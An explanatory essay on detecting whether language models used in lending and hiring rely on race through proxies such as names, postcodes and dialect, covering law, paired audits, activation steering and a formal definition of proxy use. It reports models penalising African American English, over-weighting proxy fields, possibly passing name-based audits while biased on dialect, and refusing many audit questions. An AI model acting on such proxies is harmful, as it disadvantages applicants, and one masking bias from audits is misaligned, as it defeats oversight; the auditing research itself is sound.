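# Detecting internal use of protected attributes through proxies in large models

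## Protected attributes, proxies and what can be measured inside a language model

Proxy discrimination means treating people worse on the basis of a feature that stands in for their race, sex or another legally protected characteristic. Suppose a bank asks a large language model to assess a loan application from Lakisha Washington, and the model recommends refusal. The application gives her name, postcode, income, debts and credit score. It doesn't state her race, but her name and postcode could stand in for it.

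The bank can compare this answer with the model's answers to other applications. Researchers can also examine the numbers the model computed while producing the answer for signs that it inferred the applicant's race and that the inference counted against her. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) notes that language models are not yet standard as stand-alone credit scorers and usually do worse than conventional models on tables of figures. Language models may instead play a supporting role, extracting information from free text for a conventional model to use, and bias could enter the decision that way too.

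### Two kinds of discrimination

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law restricts as a basis for decisions. In US lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of consumer credit rights. Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers nine characteristics, including disability, pregnancy and sexual orientation.

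Disparate treatment, which UK and EU lawyers call direct discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. A decision-maker can rarely defend it by showing that it is useful. For example, the EU's highest court barred insurers from setting premiums by sex, even though sex helps predict claims.

Disparate impact, called indirect discrimination in the UK and EU, means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group more than others and lacks sufficient justification. A minimum income for borrowers would be an example if it excluded far more women than men and the lender could not show a good enough reason.

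European law on direct discrimination reaches further than American law. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) explains that US claimants must generally show an intention to discriminate or an explicit classification by the attribute, while EU law requires no intention. In the UK, even a mistaken guess about the attribute can be enough. The official notes to the *Equality Act 2010* give an example of direct race discrimination in which an employer rejects a white applicant because his African-sounding name makes the employer think he is black. This example is relevant to language models because a model can only guess Lakisha Washington's race.

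The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed disparate impact from the regulation under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Neutral criteria now violate the regulation only if they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" by protected characteristic. The change took effect on July 21, 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the organisation that represents the plaintiffs, reports that the National Urban League and another group sued in October to overturn the rule. Disparate impact still applies in US employment and housing law. While the rule stands, though, an applicant who brings a claim under the credit act must address how the lender reached its decision, because figures on whom its decisions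 hurt are not enough on their own.

### Proxy capacity and proxy use

A proxy is a feature that may stand in for a protected attribute, as a postcode may for race. Scholars disagree about what else a feature needs to count as a proxy.

Calling something a proxy can mean two different things. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) contrasts the sentence "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" with the claim that a credit model uses zip code as a proxy for race. The first describes an association between where people live and their race, which would hold even if nobody had built a credit model, while the second describes how a particular model works. Proxy capacity is how well the protected attribute can be recovered from a feature. Proxy use occurs when a decision process computes something that tracks the protected attribute and this affects the output.

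The capacity to predict a protected attribute from other data is very common, so it proves little about whether a system uses that attribute. Weerts and colleagues note that a modern algorithm could probably predict skin colour from face images, but this does not mean that every face recognition system uses that information to anyone's disadvantage.

In Tschantz's framework, a proxy is an input to the model or a combination of inputs. In a language model, the proxy for race may exist only in an intermediate step of the computation. For example, if an application doesn't state the applicant's race, the model may still infer something equivalent to "probably Black" from the name and postcode and pass it to later steps.

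Deleting the race field does little because a model can infer race by combining other fields. Suppose one applicant in ten is Black, which makes the odds 1 to 9, and Black applicants are six times as likely as others to live in a certain postcode. For someone from that postcode, the odds become 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. If Black applicants are also twelve times as likely to have a certain first name, and name and postcode are unrelated within each group, the odds for a person with both rise to 72 to 9, or 89%, compared with 57% for the name alone.

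US lenders rarely hold data on applicants' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses when they check their own decisions for bias. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, uses the same arithmetic to test proxy capacity. The test uses the single most revealing value or range of a feature, because an average over all its values can hide a revealing one. Weerts and colleagues found such a case in a dataset drawn from the 1994 US census. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overall association between sex and a person's relationship to the householder was only 0.271, although the entries "husband" and "wife" reveal sex almost perfectly. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, also shows that a fixed cut-off treats groups unequally. If a feature counts as a proxy only when it makes group membership 95% probable, the revealing value must be 19 times as common among members as among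 others for a group that is half the population, and about 614 times as common for a group that is 3% of it.

Language models guess race more accurately than the standard method lenders use, which combines census figures on surnames and places. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) gave several models the names and counties of 10,000 Florida voters, 2,500 from each of four racial groups, and checked the answers against the race the voters had reported. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was right for 83.8% of the voters, and the standard method for 68.2%. The gap was widest for Black voters, of whom the model identified 81.7% and the standard method 48.8%. Without first names, the model's accuracy fell to 76.0%, so they account for a good part of its advantage. Because Dasanaike asked for race directly, the results show only that the models can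 infer it. A model asked only about a loan might never do so.

A bank could strip out names and postcodes as well, but free text has no fixed list of fields to strip. Staufer's *LLMs Infer Protected Attributes Beyond Proxy Features* reports early results in which changes of tone, spelling errors and local references in a prompt shifted the jobs that models recommended. The study did not tie those cues to particular groups, so it shows sensitivity to style more than inference of race. Deletion also cannot remove group differences in the outcome being predicted. Weerts and colleagues point out that if the outcome is associated with a protected attribute, any sufficiently accurate prediction will reproduce the association. If repayment rates differ between groups because incomes do, a model could approve the groups at different rates without computing anything about race.

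### From an application to a decision

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-12B, the Google model at the centre of Tripathy and Buckmann's work, has 48. At each layer, every token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it, and the layer adds the result of further arithmetic. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation.

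Information flows only forwards through the text, so the activation for "Lakisha" cannot reflect a credit score that appears three lines later. The activation at the last token can reflect the whole text, including the name, postcode and income, and this is the activation Tripathy and Buckmann examined.

Training produces the rules for these steps by adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. The resulting activations have no labels, so researchers have to work out what they represent. The most common idea is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations.

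A map helps here. North is a direction on a map, and anyone can say how far north a town lies without knowing how far east it is. An activation is a point in the same sense, except that its map has thousands of dimensions. A concept lies along a direction if inputs that differ in that concept tend to differ in their position along that line. To find a direction for race, Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two in each pair matched in income, credit score, loan size and location, and differed in whether the name was one that Americans associate with Black or with White people. At each layer they subtracted one activation from the other and averaged the differences:

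$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{i,\text{Black}} - h_{i,\text{White}}\right)$$

Here $h$ is an activation at the last token, $N$ is the number of pairs, and $\mu$ is the direction. The subtraction cancels anything the two names do not affect. A new application's position along the direction is the dot product of its activation with $\mu$.

After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine which token comes next. Tripathy and Buckmann blocked every token except "A" for approve and "B" for deny, so the model approves the loan if A scores higher than B. The difference between the two scores measures how firm the decision is, and a name can change the decision only by changing that difference.

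### Encoded, potent, used

Three separate claims about an attribute are easy to run together:

- It is *encoded* if it can be read from the model's activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict the attribute from activations. A probe that fails does not settle the matter, since, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out, another predictor may find a relationship that the first one missed.
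- It is *potent* if changing it in the activations can change the output. One way to check is steering, which means adding some multiple of the concept's direction to the activations while the model runs.
- It is *used* if it does affect the output in ordinary operation, on the applications that really come in and with nobody tampering.

An attribute that a model uses is also potent, because differences in it are already changing outputs. But an attribute can be potent without being used, as a made-up model shows. The model's last activation holds just two numbers: $c$, the strength of the applicant's finances, and $r$, which is 1 for a Black-associated name and 0 for a White-associated one. The model approves the applicant when its score is above zero.

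If the score is $c$, race is encoded but not potent, because anyone can read race from $r$ but altering $r$ never changes a decision. Now let the score be $c$ minus a penalty equal to the amount by which $r$ exceeds 5. Race is then potent, because an analyst who sets $r$ to 20 will turn approvals into denials. But the model doesn't use race, because no real application has an $r$ above 1, so the penalty is always zero in practice and the name never affects the decision. The model uses race only if the score is something like $c - r$, so that an applicant with $c = 0.5$ gets the loan under one name and not under the other.

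Tripathy and Buckmann's results on Gemma-3-12B look much like the version with the penalty. The model approved 27.27% of applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The average difference between the two groups' activations grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 just before the last. Adding the race direction at certain middle layers turned nearly all of 32 approvals for White-associated names into denials. Directions built from pairs of names within one racial group had far less effect, which suggests that the result is related to race and that not just any similar disturbance would produce it.

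However, the nearly complete reversal required adding 40 times the average difference between the groups. That difference was about 1% of the size of an activation, so the addition was roughly two-fifths as large as the activation itself, far more than a change of name would ordinarily produce. The matching approval rates also do not quite prove that the model ignored the names. The two applications got different decisions in 22 of the 1,500 pairs, 12 in favour of the White-associated name and 10 in favour of the Black-associated one. These differences may be quirks of individual names, or small effects of race that happen to cancel out. The figures support the conclusion that any use of demographic information left no detectable gap between the groups' approval rates, which is narrower than Tripathy and Buckmann's conclusion that the model does not use such information in its decisions.

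### Three views of what would settle the matter

People who agree on all these definitions still disagree about what would show that race affected Lakisha Washington's application. Some think testing inputs and outputs is enough, because any discrimination that matters will show up in a paired audit, which submits two applications that differ only in a signal of the protected attribute. Others think proxy use depends on the model's internal computation, so two models could give the same answer to every application even though only one of them uses race. A third view is that what counts as a proxy is a legal and moral question, so no measurement can show that a postcode stood in for race until someone has settled which uses of postcodes are wrong.

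## The view that testing inputs and outputs is enough

On the view that testing inputs and outputs is enough, an auditor can learn everything that matters by changing the application and watching the decision. If a bank's model refuses Lakisha Washington a loan that it would have given Emily Walsh on the same figures, Washington has lost the loan because of her name, whatever the model computed internally. If both women would have got the same answer, it is hard to say how her name harmed her, again whatever the model computed.

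Testing from outside also has practical advantages. It needs no access to a model's weights, the numbers set in training, which developers guard as trade secrets. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical job applicant who asks a court for access to an employer's model to fine-tune it or probe its internal representations. The developer objects that this would expose trade secrets, and the judge agrees. An auditor who can submit test applications doesn't need that access. A test application also passes through the whole system, including any instructions the bank adds to the prompt, any conventional scoring model and any loan officer who reviews the result, whereas activations describe only the language model.

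Courts already use this kind of evidence. As Cen and colleagues explain, a US claimant who alleges disparate impact in employment begins by showing a statistical disparity in outcomes. The employer can answer that the practice serves a business need, and the claimant must then show that a less discriminatory alternative would also have served that need. A common test for the disparity is the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate raises concern if it is below 80% of the highest rate for any group.

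However, disparities among real applicants can have other causes, such as differences in income. A paired audit rules those out by comparing applicants who differ only in the protected attribute.

### The paired audit

Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers who had advertised in Boston and Chicago newspapers (*Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, 2004). They took real résumés from two job sites, removed the names and contact details, and replaced the schools and employers with ones in the other city. They sorted the edited résumés into higher and lower quality before assigning names.

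Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth certificates to find first names that were much more common among Black babies than White babies, or the reverse. They then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name and dropped those that didn't suggest the expected race, such as Jerome, which many people didn't perceive as a Black name. For most advertisements, they picked four suitable résumés, two of higher quality and two of lower quality, and randomly chose one from each pair to carry a Black-sounding name. Interested employers left messages on voicemail lines that the researchers had set up.

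Of the 4,870 résumés sent, those with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%, or 0.67 times as often. A White-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black-sounding ones.

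The names were assigned at random, so the two sets of résumés were equally good on average, and employers who ignored names would have called both back at about the same rate. This reasoning applies to employers as a group, but no employer saw the same résumé under two names, so nobody can say whether a particular refusal was due to the name or the résumé.

With a language model, an auditor can submit one application as Lakisha Washington's, submit it again as Emily Walsh's in a fresh session, and compare the two answers. These tests are also cheap enough to run in large numbers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes an audit with 24,024 pairs of Black and White résumés for each model.

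The auditor's applications should include close calls, because a different name is unlikely to change the decision on an applicant who is far above or below the bar. The auditor should also submit identical applications several times to see how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports such a check on 352 emergency cases. Seven of the ten models gave the same answers in all five runs, but one was fully consistent on only 3.72% of the cases. If that model's answer changed when a patient's race was changed, this would be very weak evidence that race was the reason.

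Auditors who make many comparisons must also allow for chance. With 36 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, about two should look significant even if names have no effect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Vohra and Ravikiran registered 36 comparisons in advance, across hiring, lending and medical triage, and that none remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Switching between ratings and rankings affected the answers about as much as the demographic signals did. Earlier audits had found gaps, including one with 750,000 prompts in which models favoured White female-sounding names for jobs and salaries. The evidence that names sway language models is therefore mixed, and results depend on the model and on how the auditor asks.

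### Dialect

An applicant's writing can also suggest race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, borrowed a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers of different dialects from recordings. They gave language models tweets in African American English or standard American English and asked about the people who wrote them. One set paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard American English translations, so that the meaning stayed the same. They called the method "matched guise probing", but it relies on the models' outputs, not on a probe in the sense of a classifier trained on activations.

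The researchers tested 12 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so the results describe older models. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models chose conviction 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When the prompt said the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans explicitly, the adjectives the models most strongly associated with them were all positive, while those most strongly associated with the dialect were all negative.

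Hofmann and colleagues concluded that a general bias against dialects or mistakes couldn't adequately explain the results. They had also tested the models on texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and on texts with random errors.

Newer models still show the pattern. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, between January and March 2026. In one experiment, the models read short biographies that differed only in the person's name, and they judged people with Black-associated names hireable 3.1 percentage points more often, on average, than people with White-associated names. In the other, they read self-introductions in the two dialects, and they judged the writers hireable 30.5 points less often when the text was in African American English. All 19 models favored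 Black-associated names in the first experiment and disfavored African American English in the second, though the dialect gap was statistically significant in only 14.

The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because one set of texts described a person and the other was written by one. Still, a hiring audit that varied only names would have found a small advantage for Black applicants and missed a large penalty for using a dialect that many of them use. Törnberg suggests that developers may have trained models to avoid the kind of bias that auditors most often look for. That explanation fits the results, but the experiments didn't test it.

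### Screening the inputs

Lenders also check a model's inputs and often remove fields that reveal too much about a protected attribute. Sharma quotes earlier research that found institutions keeping "green and yellow and red lists for variables", without firm guidance from regulators on where to draw the lines.

Sharma's proxy test supplies a line. If a group makes up a share $\pi$ of the population, the test flags a feature when the group's share among people in some region of its values reaches

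$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

A region can be a single value, such as one postcode, or a range, such as the lowest tenth of incomes. The lender chooses the strength of evidence to act on, $B$, which is how many times as common the region must be among group members as among everyone else. The formula is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the initial odds of membership, $\pi/(1-\pi)$, by $B$ and converts the result to a probability.

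The formula shows why a fixed 95% cut-off treats groups unequally. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. For a group that is half the population, the odds start at 1 to 1, so the feature has to multiply them by 19. For a group that is 3% of the population, the odds start at 3 to 97, so the feature has to multiply them by 19 × 97/3, or about 614. Sharma instead keeps $B$ the same for every group. With $B$ at 19, the cut-off stays at 95% for the larger group and falls to 37% for the smaller one.

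The choice of $B$ is still a matter of judgement. Credit scores differ between racial groups, but lenders treat them as acceptable, so Sharma proposes using such features as reference points. That would tie the standard to what the industry already does. Upstart, Sharma's employer, funded the work and has patents pending on some of the methods.

Lenders' uncertainty about race causes another problem. Suppose a lender's estimate gives every member of a group a 90% chance of belonging to it and everyone else a 10% chance. A region where 95% of people are members will then appear to have 86%, so a 95% cut-off will miss it. Sharma lowers the cut-off to compensate. This correction doesn't work if the lender is testing postcodes and its estimates of race also come from postcodes.

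The test also checks only one feature at a time. With $B$ at 19, it passes both the postcode that is six times as common among Black applicants as among others and the first name that is twelve times as common. Together they multiply the odds by 72, far over the limit, and a model that receives both can combine them.

Free text is harder still, because it has no list of features to screen. A covering letter can suggest race through its vocabulary, grammar, spelling or subject matter, or through some combination that nobody thought to check. Treating the whole letter as one feature doesn't help, because almost every letter is unique. Each "value" then has only one writer, so the group's share is either 0% or 100%, and the test would flag every member's letter.

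For language models, Sharma suggests training a separate classifier to estimate the writer's group from the text, and rewriting texts that reveal too much, perhaps into standard English. Researchers haven't extensively evaluated whether such rewriting preserves the meaning. The classifier, like the original test, would measure only proxy capacity, so it would flag a letter that revealed the writer's group even if the lending model didn't use that information.

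### How much reliance the evidence supports

Few people would defend a lender whose decisions depended on first names, so auditors who vary the name can treat any consistent change in the decision as a warning. But fields such as neighbourhood or occupation may correlate with race and also help predict the outcome, so some effect on the decision could be reasonable.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, built a task in which they could calculate how much effect the evidence supports. They simulated patients, described them with numbers under clinical-sounding labels, and asked a model which of two patients should have priority. In the main version, each patient had twelve fields. Eight always contributed to the patient's true risk, and the other four were proxies whose values shifted with membership in a group that the prompt never mentioned.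 Wu and Xiao set how much the proxies added to the risk, which in some versions was nothing.

For each of 99 pairs, they took one patient and replaced the four proxy values with those the same patient would have had in the other group. Everything else stayed the same. The model's reliance on the proxies is the average change in how often it picked that patient:

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{1}{99}\sum_{p=1}^{99}\left(c_{p,1} - c_{p,0}\right)$$

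Here $c_{p,1}$ is how often the model chose the patient in pair $p$ when the proxies had one group's values, and $c_{p,0}$ is how often it did so when they had the other group's values. Each is an average over two prompts because the researchers presented every pair in both orders.

They compared this figure with the rule that had generated the risks and with a Bayesian linear regression that learned from the same 80 patients with known risk scores that the language model saw in its prompt. The regression shows how much reliance those examples could justify.

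When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression's reliance averaged zero, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 21 percentage points, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 24, Qwen3.7-max's 25 and GPT-5.6 Terra's 29. Wu and Xiao then made the proxies more predictive in steps, until the regression's reliance reached 23 points. Across Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen, reliance rose by an average of only 0.05 points for each point the regression's rose. A repeated measurement of GPT-5.6 Terra gave 0.28, still far below the 1 that would mean full adjustment.

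DeepSeek's results show why a changed decision is hard to interpret. Its reliance was 24 points when the proxies were useless, and 21 points when the regression's reliance was 23. An ordinary audit would have reported two similar effects, although the first was almost entirely unjustified and the second was about right. Models can also rely on a field too little. In a version without example patients, Wu and Xiao gave predictive proxies names related to neighbourhoods and occupations instead of biomarkers. Sonnet's reliance then fell 9.6 to 12.1 points below the reliance implied by the true rule. The same 20-point change could therefore be over-reliance, appropriate reliance or under-reliance, depending on whether the evidence supports a change of 0, 20 or 40 points.

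Checking accuracy doesn't solve this. In one condition, the models' accuracy differed by only about two points, while their reliance on the proxies differed by 16.7 points.

Part of the excess came from how the values were labelled. Wu and Xiao sorted each proxy's values into four bands and labelled them either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Both versions carried the same information, which was still useless for predicting risk. Sonnet's reliance was 8.6 points with the levels and −1.5 with the codes, and Qwen's was 26.8 and 10.1. The other two models also relied more on the proxies when they were labelled with levels, though DeepSeek's difference could have been due to chance. The models seem to have read a higher level as a sign of greater need. This gave an advantage to the group with higher values, and it could happen without the model inferring anything about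 the group. A difference between groups in an output test is therefore weak evidence that a model has inferred anyone's race.

The simulation was simple, and its proxies never accounted for more than about a third of the variation in risk. Wu and Xiao also tested Sonnet on real hospital records, using the patient's insurer and route of admission as proxies. Replacing these with values typical of the other racial group changed Sonnet's choices by only 0.2 points on average, and the regression's by 1.3. But Sonnet responded strongly to the insurer field in a separate test, where being on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, predicted the outcome. Switching a patient from private insurance to Medicaid moved its choices by 40.3 points, while the true rule supported a change of 10.4.

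Wu and Xiao did all of this without looking inside the models, so defenders of output testing can claim it as a success. Output testing will be harder with real loans, because nobody knows the true rule for repayment and a lender sees repayments only from the people it approved. A perfectly calibrated model could also be unlawful, as the EU's ban on pricing insurance by sex shows.

### What a name or dialect signals

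Changing an applicant's name changes more than their apparent race. In the Massachusetts records, 96.6% of girls called Emily had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 55.6% of girls called Lakisha. An employer who prefers Emily might be reacting to social class.

Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether, among names of the same race and sex, those whose bearers had better-educated mothers got more callbacks. The correlation was slightly or moderately negative in all four groups, but never statistically significant. With at most nine names in each group, the check could easily have missed a real effect of class, and it covered only employers in 2001.

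Language models can strongly associate race with class. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked four models what they inferred from the names in its audit. All four identified the intended race every time. One also judged 93% of the Black-associated names to be lower in status, while Qwen judged none of them that way. No model gave a White-associated name lower status. The same pair of names can therefore test for race in one model and for race and class together in another.

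Names also signal age, because they go in and out of fashion. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, collected 300,000 answers from six models that chose between first names to complete sentences. Gender influenced the choices most, followed by age, then name popularity, then race. If the Black-associated names in an audit belong mostly to a younger generation than the White-associated ones, the auditor could mistake a preference about age for one about race.

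Dialect raises a similar problem. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models and found that African American English and Nigerian Pidgin both drew more negative adjectives about housing than standard American English. Standard Nigerian English, which signals the same race and nationality as Pidgin but has more prestige in Nigeria, did better in some contexts. That suggests the models were responding partly to prestige.

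An auditor can deal with some of this by choosing names that match in age and perceived status. But an audit reveals only the effects of the signals it varies, and no one has a complete list of the ways an application can suggest race. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) argues that input-output tests work well for a definite requirement, such as a PhD, but poorly for a concept such as gender, which may depend on many pieces of information at once. It proposes changing the model's internal states instead.

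The measured bias also depends on the form of the test. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally and Smerdon, 2026) found more bias when models compared texts in two dialects directly than when they judged each text alone. A bank that tests applications one at a time could therefore underestimate the bias in a system that ranks applicants against each other. Models can also refuse to answer test questions. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026), which applied ten audit tools to ten models, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 83% of the hiring questions that depended on age but only 8% of those that depended on social class. The tools could generally detect bias, but they ranked the models differently by how much they had.

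Even a test that covered every relevant signal would not show whether a model uses race in a way that other parts of its computation mask, or whether two models with identical answers compute them in the same way.

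## The view that proxy use is a fact about the computation

If proxy use is a fact about the computation, a model uses race when some step in reaching its decisions both tracks race and affects the outcome. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines this precisely and presents software that checks for it in decision trees and other small models whose steps a person can read. A companion paper on privacy, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), applies the same definition to cases such as the retailer Target, which predicted from customers' shopping which of them were pregnant and marketed baby products to them.

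### Four loan programs

Datta and colleagues start with four simple programs that a bank might use to decide on home loans. Suppose equal numbers of applicants come from each of four postcodes. Everyone in W1 and W2 is white, and everyone in B1 and B2 is Black. In each postcode, half the applicants are keen to borrow and half have little interest.

| Program | Who gets a loan | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved |
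|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | White applicants | 100% | 0% |
| Inferred use | Applicants from W1 or W2 | 100% | 0% |
| No use | Applicants from W1 or B1 | 50% | 50% |
| Masked use | Keen applicants from W1 or W2, and reluctant applicants from B1 or B2 | 50% | 50% |

The masked program in the table is a version of their example in which the approval rates are exactly equal. The bank wants to lend to white people without its figures showing this, so it also makes offers to Black applicants who will probably turn them down. It ends up lending to every keen white applicant and no keen Black applicant.

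Approval rates are enough to identify the explicit and inferred programs, but the no-use and masked programs have identical approval rates. These two programs differ in how they group postcodes. The no-use program groups W1 with B1, and membership in that group is unrelated to race. The masked program groups W1 with W2, which separates applicants perfectly by race, and then treats the two races in opposite ways depending on how keen the applicant is.

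An auditor who can submit test applications can learn more than approval rates. Moving a keen applicant from W1 to B1 changes the masked program's answer but not the no-use program's. There are four postcodes and two levels of interest, so eight test applications would fully reveal either rule. Datta and colleagues claim only that telling the two programs apart from outside is "non-trivial". For a real lender it would be, because the auditor wouldn't know which of many fields was hiding the effect. The example therefore shows that outcome statistics can miss proxy use. Showing that no amount of input-output testing could settle whether a program uses a proxy would take a separate argument.

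An overall figure can also understate the associations within a rule's parts even when nobody intends to hide them. Datta and colleagues found an example in the promotion rule from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case brought by firefighters in New Haven after their department decided to promote nobody because too few minority candidates had qualified in an exam. The rule handled candidates for lieutenant and captain separately. On a scale from 0 to 1, race had an association of 0.044 with the rule's overall result, but 0.051 and 0.060 with the results of its two branches. These differences are small and come from only 118 firefighters.

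### Association and influence

Datta and colleagues test a program by splitting it in two. One part is an intermediate computation, such as "does the applicant live in W1 or W2?" The other is the rest of the program, which takes the result as an input. The program uses a proxy for race if it can be split so that the intermediate result is strongly associated with race and influences the decision.

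The result and race must each predict the other. In the example, a full postcode predicts race, but race doesn't predict the postcode, because each group lives in two postcodes. Without this two-way requirement, the no-use program would count as using race merely because it reads postcodes. Most machine-learning models would also count, since their inputs together can usually predict race.

Tschantz finds this requirement odd. In a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, a locker number reveals its user's sex, yet it doesn't count as a proxy, because knowing someone's sex doesn't tell you their locker. Datta and colleagues replied that a model can use the number to work out the locker room, which is the proxy. Their reply makes sense if the aim is to find the step at which a model starts sorting people by sex, because a model that uses locker numbers without grouping them by room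 has no such step.

Perfect proxies are rare, so Datta and colleagues measure the strength of the association:

$$d(X,Z) = 1-\frac{H(X\mid Z)+H(Z\mid X)}{H(X,Z)}$$

Here $X$ is the intermediate result, $Z$ is the protected attribute, and $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. $H(X\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains about $X$ once $Z$ is known, and $H(X,Z)$ is the uncertainty about the pair. The measure is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

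Suppose a yes/no test of an applicant's neighbourhood matches race 90% of the time, and the two groups are equal in size. Someone who knows the applicant's race can guess the test result with a 10% chance of error, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The same is true of guessing race from the result. The uncertainty about the pair is 1 bit for race plus 0.469 for the result, so

$$d = 1-\frac{0.469+0.469}{1.469}\approx 0.36$$

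The scale is stricter than it looks, because an auditor who set the threshold at 0.5 would not flag any such test that matched race less than about 94% of the time.

The other measure is influence:

$$\iota = \Pr\left[\,p_2(x,\,p_1(x)) \neq p_2(x,\,p_1(x'))\,\right]$$

Here $p_1$ is the intermediate computation, $p_2$ is the rest of the program, and $x$ and $x'$ are two applicants picked at random. The auditor replaces the first applicant's intermediate result with the second applicant's, keeps everything else about the first applicant the same, and checks whether the decision changes. If the neighbourhood test alone decides the loan, the decision changes whenever the two applicants' results differ. That happens half the time, so the influence is 0.5. If the bank uses the test only for the one application in five that its other criteria don't settle, the influence falls to 0.1.

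The postcode test has an influence of 0.5 in both the no-use and the masked program. Its association with race is 0 in the no-use program and 1 in the masked one. The masked program's final decisions have no association with race, so approval rates do not reveal that it uses postcode as a proxy for race.

### Searching a program and judging what turns up

Datta and colleagues' software calculates both measures for every expression in a program and reports each expression that exceeds thresholds the user has chosen. The search is sound, meaning that every expression it reports does exceed the thresholds, and complete, meaning that it misses none that do. Both guarantees apply only to proxy use as Datta and colleagues define it, and they say their definition doesn't cover every kind of indirect discrimination.

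In one test, they removed sex from the data and then trained a decision tree to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, as a stand-in for approving a loan. The search flagged the tree's first question, which was about a relationship field. That field reveals sex in most cases because its possible values include "husband" and "wife". The software can also repair a model by replacing expressions with constants. Here it kept the flagged question and replaced a later one about education, which made the answer to the first question matter much less.

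Datta and colleagues define proxy use as a fact about the computation, but they treat it as only part of what makes a decision discriminatory. They leave it to a person, whom they call a "normative judgment oracle", to decide whether each reported use is acceptable. A person must also choose the thresholds. In the companion paper, they describe a model that predicted which Portuguese pupils were likely to fail a class. The model relied partly on how long pupils studied, which was associated with how much alcohol they drank. Datta and colleagues thought this was acceptable because study time clearly matters to grades, but said they might have worried if the proxy had been the father's education.

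### Why input-output behaviour is not enough

The argument that input-output behaviour can't settle whether a model uses race is a theorem. Datta and colleagues list four properties that a definition of proxy use ought to have:

- **Explicit use:** If race is an input and changing it can change the output, the model has proxy use of race.
- **Preprocessing:** If a model has proxy use of race, it still has it after someone replaces one input with a calculation that always produces the same value from the other inputs.
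- **Dummy:** Adding or removing an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- **Independence:** If a model's inputs are unrelated to race, it doesn't have proxy use of race.

They prove that no definition based only on which outputs a model gives for which inputs can have all four. The proof in the companion paper needs only three variables, each 0 or 1. Let $Z$ be race, let $X$ be a coin toss recorded on the application, and let $Y$ be 1 if $X$ and $Z$ differ and 0 if they match.

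1. A model reads $Y$ and $Z$ and approves the loan if they differ. Changing $Z$ changes the answer, so by explicit use the model has proxy use of race.
2. Give the model $X$ as an extra input that it ignores. By the dummy property, it still has proxy use.
3. Replace $Y$ with its calculation from $X$ and $Z$. By preprocessing, the model still has proxy use.
4. The model now compares the coin toss with race and then compares the result with race again. The two comparisons cancel out, and the answer is always just $X$. The model therefore ignores race, and the dummy property allows race to be dropped from the inputs without changing the verdict.
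5. What remains is a model that reads a coin toss and approves on heads. By independence it has no proxy use of race, which contradicts the verdict carried over from the earlier steps.

Anyone who wants to judge models purely by their input-output behaviour must therefore give up one of the properties, and Preprocessing is a natural choice. Tschantz describes a rival definition by Kilbertus and colleagues that disregards effects that cancel out. A defender of output testing could likewise disregard the cancelling effects in the step 4 model. That model gives each applicant the result of the coin flip regardless of race, so it is hard to name anyone it has wronged.

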